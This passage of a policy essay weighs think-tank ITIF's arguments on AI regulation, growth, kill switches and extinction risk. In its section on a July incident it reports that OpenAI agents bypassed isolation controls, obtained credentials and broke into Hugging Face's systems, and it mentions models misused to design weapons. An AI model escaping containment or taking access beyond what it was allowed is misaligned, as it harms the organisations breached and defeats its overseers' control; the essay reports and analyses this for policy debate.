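So far, AI does not appear to have raised productivity growth by as much as Atkinson's calculation needs. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, American productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022, slightly more than the calculation needs. But to CSIS, the pattern across sectors looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover than an effect of AI. Carollo and colleagues also think the pickup mostly predates generative AI. They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far but expect large, lasting effects later.

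Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, separates AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the data centre boom has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when the effect of rising share prices is included. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. These figures leave out any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

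Yet Furman's forecast is close to Atkinson's. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?") that Furman said in July he expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and that AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more pessimistic. He calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026, meaning that the same workers with the same equipment were producing less.

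The most encouraging evidence comes from individual firms. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, summarises a study by Tania Babina and colleagues covering 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster saw their total factor productivity grow 7.5 percentage points more over the six years, or roughly one point a year. The result holds after accounting for earlier productivity trends and industry-specific shocks. But it can't simply be scaled up to the whole economy, because the study compares firms with one another and some of the gain may be business taken from competitors.

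One extra point a year is therefore a reasonable forecast, but it is much less clear that regulation is preventing it. In July Furman sorted companies into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't succeeded yet. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. This is happening in a country that, as Ramzanali and Lenhart complain, has mostly relied on laws written for other purposes to govern AI. Repealing a safety rule would not show a company how to use AI.

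Atkinson's own examples at the roundtable also suggest this. To show that American leadership was not assured, he cited local opposition to data centres, fear of losing jobs, and polls in which 42 percent of Americans expected AI to have more drawbacks than benefits, while 88 percent of people in China expected more benefits than drawbacks. If people distrust AI, rules that reassured them might speed up its adoption. Castro and McLaughlin predicted the reverse in 2019, when they warned that creating a safety board would lead the public to think algorithms are inherently risky. There is little data to support either prediction.

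### What do rules cost?

The broadest estimates are of limited use here because they cover regulation of every kind and count only its costs. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) cites a study that put compliance costs in 2012 at $13,000 per employee, in 2024 dollars, and higher for small firms. In Britain, *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) reports that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as long on compliance per employee as medium-sized ones. It also says that good regulation can promote innovation.

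Studies of the GDPR are more relevant to AI. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. That is strong evidence that a digital rule can do substantial economic harm, although some of those apps may have depended on data their users would rather have kept private.

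In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen estimated in a 2023 study that these rules reduced innovation by 5 to 6 percent. They found that the rules reduced incremental improvements but found no such effect on radical inventions. This should matter to a follower of Schumpeter, who cares most about radical inventions.

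Rules can also help a new technology. *Enabling Regulation and the Alignment of Regulatory Mechanisms to Accommodate Technological Change* uses the American rule for small drones as a case study, because older aviation rules assumed a crew on board. ITIF's 2019 report gives a similar example from Iceland, where drones made thousands of deliveries under rules more permissive than America's but still with mandatory conditions.

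The history of electricity supports neither side as clearly. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) said that factories began electrifying faster only after 1914–17, when regulations had loosened. But Paul David, the economic historian whose 1990 paper Rinehart cites, attributed the change to regulated utilities cutting their rates relative to other prices.

Much of this evidence concerns the burden on small and new firms. Castro and McLaughlin also point to this burden, warning that the cost of proving an AI system safe would keep start-ups out. This concern is somewhat at odds with *Big Is Beautiful*, where Atkinson and Lind want small firms to follow the same rules as large ones and are not very concerned about having fewer start-ups. Someone who shares their view should worry more about rules that slow the largest firms than about compliance costs that mainly hurt small ones.

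### What ITIF wants instead

Atkinson turned to regulation in Part 7 of his 2026 series on economic war with China, published on 21 September. According to ITIF's summary, he argues that the regulatory state has become a "major headwind" for the industries on which national power depends. He thinks incremental reform won't be enough and wants regulation to follow national developmentalism, in which the state helps domestic firms compete with foreign rivals. In an earlier announcement, ITIF (2022) had already called for meeting regulatory goals "with minimal effects on competitiveness".

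Atkinson's test differs from the innovation principle because it takes the industry into account. Under the innovation principle, a regulator asks how serious the harm is and whether existing law can deal with it, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the product is a chatbot or a toaster. Atkinson's test treats slowing an AI developer or a chip maker as a strategic drawback that the same rule would not have for a toaster company. AI developers would do well under either test, but Atkinson's gives them an advantage even when the harm is the same.

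Castro's agenda for Congress is milder. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published on 16 November 2026, he describes two possible coalitions. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might unite behind data centre moratoriums, pauses in AI development, heavy taxes on AI companies and broad rules on everything from model safety to competition. In the other, which Castro prefers, pragmatists from both parties would work together to get AI used in health care, education and transport. They would also fund AI safety research, support the federal centre for AI standards, make data centre operators pay their fair share of electricity costs, and set environmental standards.

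This is far from a programme of deregulation. Its weakness is that Castro judges the restrictive proposals together. He grants that some may address legitimate concerns but doesn't say which. His two paths give little help to a senator who wants safety rules for AI models but no moratorium on data centres.

### Where the positions come from

The 2019 report has at least two intellectual sources. Its notes cite Atkinson on jobs and on European innovation policy, and it argues, much as he does, that higher productivity lowers prices or raises wages and that people create new jobs by spending the difference. But Castro and McLaughlin cite Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, to support the claim that precaution usually does more harm than good, and again on America's light regulation of the early internet. Their case against precaution therefore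 owes something to a libertarian tradition that Atkinson has spent years criticising.

Castro's later work has more in common with Atkinson's ideas. *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023) includes the principle that rules should treat firms equally, which is size neutrality applied to AI. Castro's 2026 agenda includes a national robotics strategy to coordinate investment, which few libertarians would want, and it favours moving workers into more productive jobs over simply protecting them from disruption. The two men have worked at the same think tank for almost two decades and could have influenced each other, so the resemblance can't show who had the ideas first.

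Funding is another possible explanation. ITIF discloses that the Smith Richardson Foundation supported its 18-month research project on power industries. Su lists Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC, and unnamed drug and car companies as additional corporate funders, but gives no source.

Castro and McLaughlin's 2019 proposal would hold the operator of an algorithm responsible for harm, rather than its developer. If a bank bought a flawed lending system, the bank would be responsible for the harm it caused. This would particularly suit companies that sell AI. Castro and McLaughlin argue that operators choose how to use the system and already have to obey laws such as those against discrimination. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't follow from innovation economics, which is a theory about productivity and doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

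Other positions are harder to explain by funding, especially Atkinson's views on work. In the 2025 article, he predicted that AI would probably not be revolutionary over the next decade. He also rejected the idea that AI should be a partner to workers, because replacing them raises productivity more. An AI company is unlikely to pay anyone to say that when two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI will mean fewer jobs. The call for data centres to pay for their electricity is weak evidence of independence, because Atkinson told the House roundtable that all the leading AI developers had already promised to keep their electricity demand from raising consumers' bills.

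## Does ITIF's argument hold for catastrophic AI risks?

Castro and McLaughlin made an exception to the innovation principle for nuclear power. Human extinction caused by AI would be worse and less reversible than any reactor accident, so ITIF needs a reason for not extending the exception to AI.

Castro offered one on 16 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month and warned that people building advanced AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent.

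In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro replies that no data support such a figure. No AI system has ever become a self-improving agent bent on eliminating people, so there is no record from which to estimate how often that happens. He says extinction would require an AI system to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would also have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome any remaining obstacles. He adds that earlier fears about technology did not come true and that more capable AI may make safety easier to achieve.

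Castro wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and study how to keep models reliable, but he opposes slowing AI development.

### How ITIF reached this position

ITIF (2016) listed the destruction of humanity by "Skynet"-like machines among the "parade of horribles" that critics of AI were predicting, along with mass unemployment and the end of privacy. In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella, a senior fellow, wrote that machine intelligence surpassing humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", which would leave plenty of time to decide what to do. Castro no longer relies on this long timescale. He points out that self-driving cars and household robots are still limited, but grants that superintelligence may be neither impossible nor distant. The advice to wait is harder to defend without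 Moschella's timescale.

ITIF addressed catastrophic AI risk most carefully in December 2023, at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared fears of "God-like AI" with the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she told senators that the absence of catastrophe was no reason to ignore potential risks, and that they could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence, watch for it and prepare a plan for its arrival.

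Atkinson's main contribution is *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), a book he wrote with Moschella to correct 40 "myths" about technology. According to ITIF's announcement (2024), they find technology's effect on society "overwhelmingly positive". ITIF's *Agree to Disagree* (2024) connects this to innovation economics by arguing that hostile attitudes reduce both enthusiasm for innovation and the government efforts needed to spur it. On this view, pessimism itself harms the economy. That gives Atkinson a reason to want fewer false alarms, but it isn't evidence that any particular alarm is false.

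### What do past false alarms prove?

Castro cites the black hole and "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a longer list, including nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion.

Only survivors can compile such lists. Whether technology had a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity in the last century, anyone alive to check would find that it hadn't happened, so we can't infer from our survival which figure is closer to the truth.

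ITIF can reasonably reply that this objection applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Much of what Palladium lists is famine, resource wars and social collapse, which many people would have survived and recorded. Those forecasts visibly failed, and a long run of failures is a fair reason to trust the next forecaster less.

It is still no substitute for examining the forecast, and Palladium accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction needs separate evaluation. Physicists could dismiss the black hole because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines more capable than people. Bourgon (2023), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar point in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, at the hearing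 where Omaar testified. He said that general AI would be different and that the playbook of the past fifty years would not work for it.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Castro is right that nobody has measured Hubinger's 10 percent, which is a personal estimate. Sceptics outside ITIF also distrust such figures. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, discusses with the psychologist Steven Pinker where these precise-sounding odds come from. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks.

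But a lack of data doesn't make the probability low. It leaves it unknown, and Castro needs it to be low, because he recommends carrying on without a pause. His chain of assumptions looks like a way to get there, since the chance of the whole sequence is the product of the chances of its steps:

P(extinction) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If all five are even odds, the result is about 3 percent, which is hardly reassuring. The later steps may also be likelier than they look on their own, because a vastly more capable system would find it easier to obtain resources and avoid detection. ITIF could fairly answer that five invented numbers are no better than one. That is true, but it counts just as much against anyone who says the risk is negligible.

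The chain also leaves out a route that Omaar included in 2023, in which a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen. This doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett 2026) notes that Anthropic had just reported criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Castro counts misuse among the real risks, and ITIF could reply that killing many people is far easier than killing everyone. Still, a government might reasonably slow a technology down to prevent mass deaths.

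### The July incident

Castro writes that researchers have seen agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, get around restrictions "in controlled environments", but by then agents had also done so outside such environments. Two days later, his colleague David Kertai described one case in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*. In July, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, obtained credentials and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then had to revoke credentials, rebuild compromised infrastructure and quarantine model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

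Two links in Castro's chain partly occurred in this incident: the agents gained access to resources, and people failed to contain them in time. Seven months earlier, ITIF (2025) had claimed that AI systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". The incident makes that claim look outdated.

ITIF's best answer is that OpenAI did contain the agents, and that breaking into a company's servers is very far from killing anyone. Nothing in Kertai's account suggests that the agents were trying to harm people. On this view, the July incident was a serious security failure that better security can prevent. That may be right, but "controlled environment" describes what the developer intended, and in July the controls failed.

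### Does more capable AI make safety easier?

A more capable system might be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and researchers could use it to find weaknesses in other models. Castro had already applied this reasoning to hacking. In May, ITIF (2026) quoted him as saying that the cyber threat was real but the only solution was for American companies to defend themselves with AI.

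This is a good argument for having capable models, but a weaker one for building the next generation quickly. If developers paused tomorrow, safety researchers would still have today's models and would gain time to use them. ITIF could reply that the next generation might be much better at this work, and that attackers abroad won't wait. Which effect is larger depends on whether safeguards improve faster than capabilities. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks safeguards are not keeping up. A large enough risk would justify a slowdown even if Castro is right that the evidence doesn't show that growing capability "inevitably" makes AI harder to control.

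### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose a safety rule delays Atkinson's extra percentage point of growth by a year, leaving GDP about 1 percent lower. In a $30 trillion economy, slightly smaller than America's, the loss would be $300 billion a year, or $6 trillion over 20 years without discounting.

Against this, value 340 million American lives at $13 million each, which is close to what federal agencies use when they assess safety rules. The total is $4,420 trillion. The delay pays for itself if

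cut in extinction risk > $6 trillion / $4,420 trillion ≈ 0.14 percentage points

In effect, each American gives up about $880 a year for 20 years to be 0.14 percentage points less likely to die in an AI catastrophe.

If Hubinger is right that the risk is 10 percent, the delay has to remove roughly a seventieth of it, or about 0.14 percentage points, to be worthwhile. If the total risk is only 0.1 percent, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of it. For the five steps in Castro's chain to have a combined probability of 0.14 percent, each would need a probability of about 27 percent.

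ITIF has several replies. The calculation supports a delay only if it reduces the risk, and a year in which nobody learns anything about safety just postpones the danger. Delay can also cause deaths. If 100,000 Americans died because AI-designed treatments came a year late, the threshold would rise to about 0.17 points. The delay might also increase the risk. In a statement against a bill to ban superintelligence, ITIF (2026) quotes Castro as saying that China will not stop because America does. If a less careful developer took the lead, the delay could do more harm than good.

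So the arithmetic is easy, and the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk. Castro's scepticism about the 10 percent figure applies even more strongly here, because the effect of a delay is harder to guess than the size of the danger. But Congress has to settle on some policy, and letting the companies set the pace also relies on a guess about that effect.

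Most safety rules would cost far less than a year's growth. In the same illustration, a monitoring requirement that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 220,000. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should avoid overregulating now while they build their capacity to act later. Castro's support for publicly funded safety research fits this approach quite well. His arguments against a pause don't apply to cheaper rules, so opposing those rules would require separate arguments.

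### Kill switches and frontier models

Kertai provides some for one kind of rule, the kill switch requirement. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and a similar bill failed on the Senate floor in September. California's governor asked officials for safety recommendations that include a kill switch for frontier models. Each proposal would require developers to keep the means to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the government order them to do so in an emergency.

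Kertai warns that hackers would try to seize such a switch or fake a shutdown order. He adds that companies can already turn off their own services, and that revoking one agent's credentials may be better than shutting down a model that many people use. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be unable to shut it down. He concedes that a switch could be useful where officials have identified a dangerous system and stopping it would end the threat.

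His best evidence is that OpenAI did not publicly connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own systems until four days after it happened. A government can't switch off a system it hasn't identified, which is a good reason not to rely on a switch alone. It is also a reason to require monitoring and prompt reports, and ITIF itself recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems in 2025.

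Kertai is less convincing when he says that kill-switch powers would undermine foreign confidence in American AI. His example is the Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the department did that without any of the three proposals in force. A law that limited when officials could use the power might reassure foreign customers more than the present arrangement does.

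ITIF is more open to special rules when it discusses which models they should cover. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado criticises laws that define a frontier model by the computation used to train it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also use a large model to produce a smaller one that keeps much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The threshold will therefore cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Maldonado wants the federal AI standards centre to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

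She accepts in her proposal that some models "warrant exceptional regulation" because of what they can do, whether or not they have hurt anyone. That is consistent with the "reasonable expectation" test in ITIF's 2019 report, but not with its advice to deal with problems "if they occur".

SB 53 also applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which conflicts with the size neutrality that the Center for Data Innovation (2023) endorsed for AI rules. A model's capacity to help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Decker's point about fixed costs still holds for safety audits, but exempting small companies is harder to justify when a mistake by one of them could kill people around the world.

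For now, the exemption probably helps few companies that are small by ordinary standards, because training a model above the threshold is so expensive. New York's original law paired a similar threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms will train models above the threshold. Anyone who applies size neutrality consistently would then have to support either tougher rules for start-ups than California has or weaker rules for all companies.

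### Panic, or inside knowledge?

Atkinson attributes fear of AI to human psychology. On 8 October 2026 he published "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains". ITIF's summary of it says that people react to uncertainty with fear before reason catches up, and that giving in to such panics is bad for humanity. In 2023 he had told the Senate that it was as if a "collective panic" had swept a large share of AI "experts". Pinker (2026) takes a milder view in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that the dangers are real but doomerism may be counterproductive.

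Explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that they are wrong to be afraid. People are quick to fear snakes, for example, and some snakes are venomous. The psychology does support the narrower claim that legislators should be wary of writing laws during a scare.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Atkinson's co-author Lind (2026) compares fears of AI extinction to panic over Covid. He argues that existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with any threat from AI, and that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence. Covid is an odd comparison for someone who wants to calm people down. Moschella used it in 2023 to warn against rushed decisions, but he also noted that millions died and that supplies to treat the disease were not available.

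Lind's approach suits a faulty medical system better than the July incident, in which a general-purpose system attacked a company and the attack was not part of any business's work. He also doubts that the AI industry can regulate itself, because self-regulation has mostly succeeded in industries where the potential harm is fairly minor. The same worry applies to lawsuits and prosecutions, which mostly come after the damage. His best reply would be that the threat of liability makes companies prevent small accidents, which may also prevent large ones.

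Panic is a poor explanation for concern among the people who run AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of frontier development. Castro reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all expressed support. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Amodei called the speed of progress a warning sign.

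Castro says their expertise is worth considering but their position is "hardly new". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. But their support for a slowdown is new in the most important respect, because slowing their own products would require a large sacrifice and signing the declaration required none.

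Barrett calls the executives' warnings a misdirection play that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves, and says that if Amodei wants a slower pace he should slow his own company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (5 November 2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei could still sincerely want a common limit, even though this looks like hypocrisy, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. ITIF could argue that a common limit would benefit today's leading companies by stopping others from catching up. But Barrett distrusts the executives at least as much as ITIF has reason to, and he still wants Congress to regulate.

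The executives' request is hard to fit into Atkinson's economics, because national developmentalism gives a government little guidance on what to do when its leading companies ask to slow down. A joint slowdown would let the leading developers keep selling their current models while spending less on new ones. Atkinson and Lind excuse high profits only when those profits fund research, so they should oppose the slowdown unless they count safety work as research.
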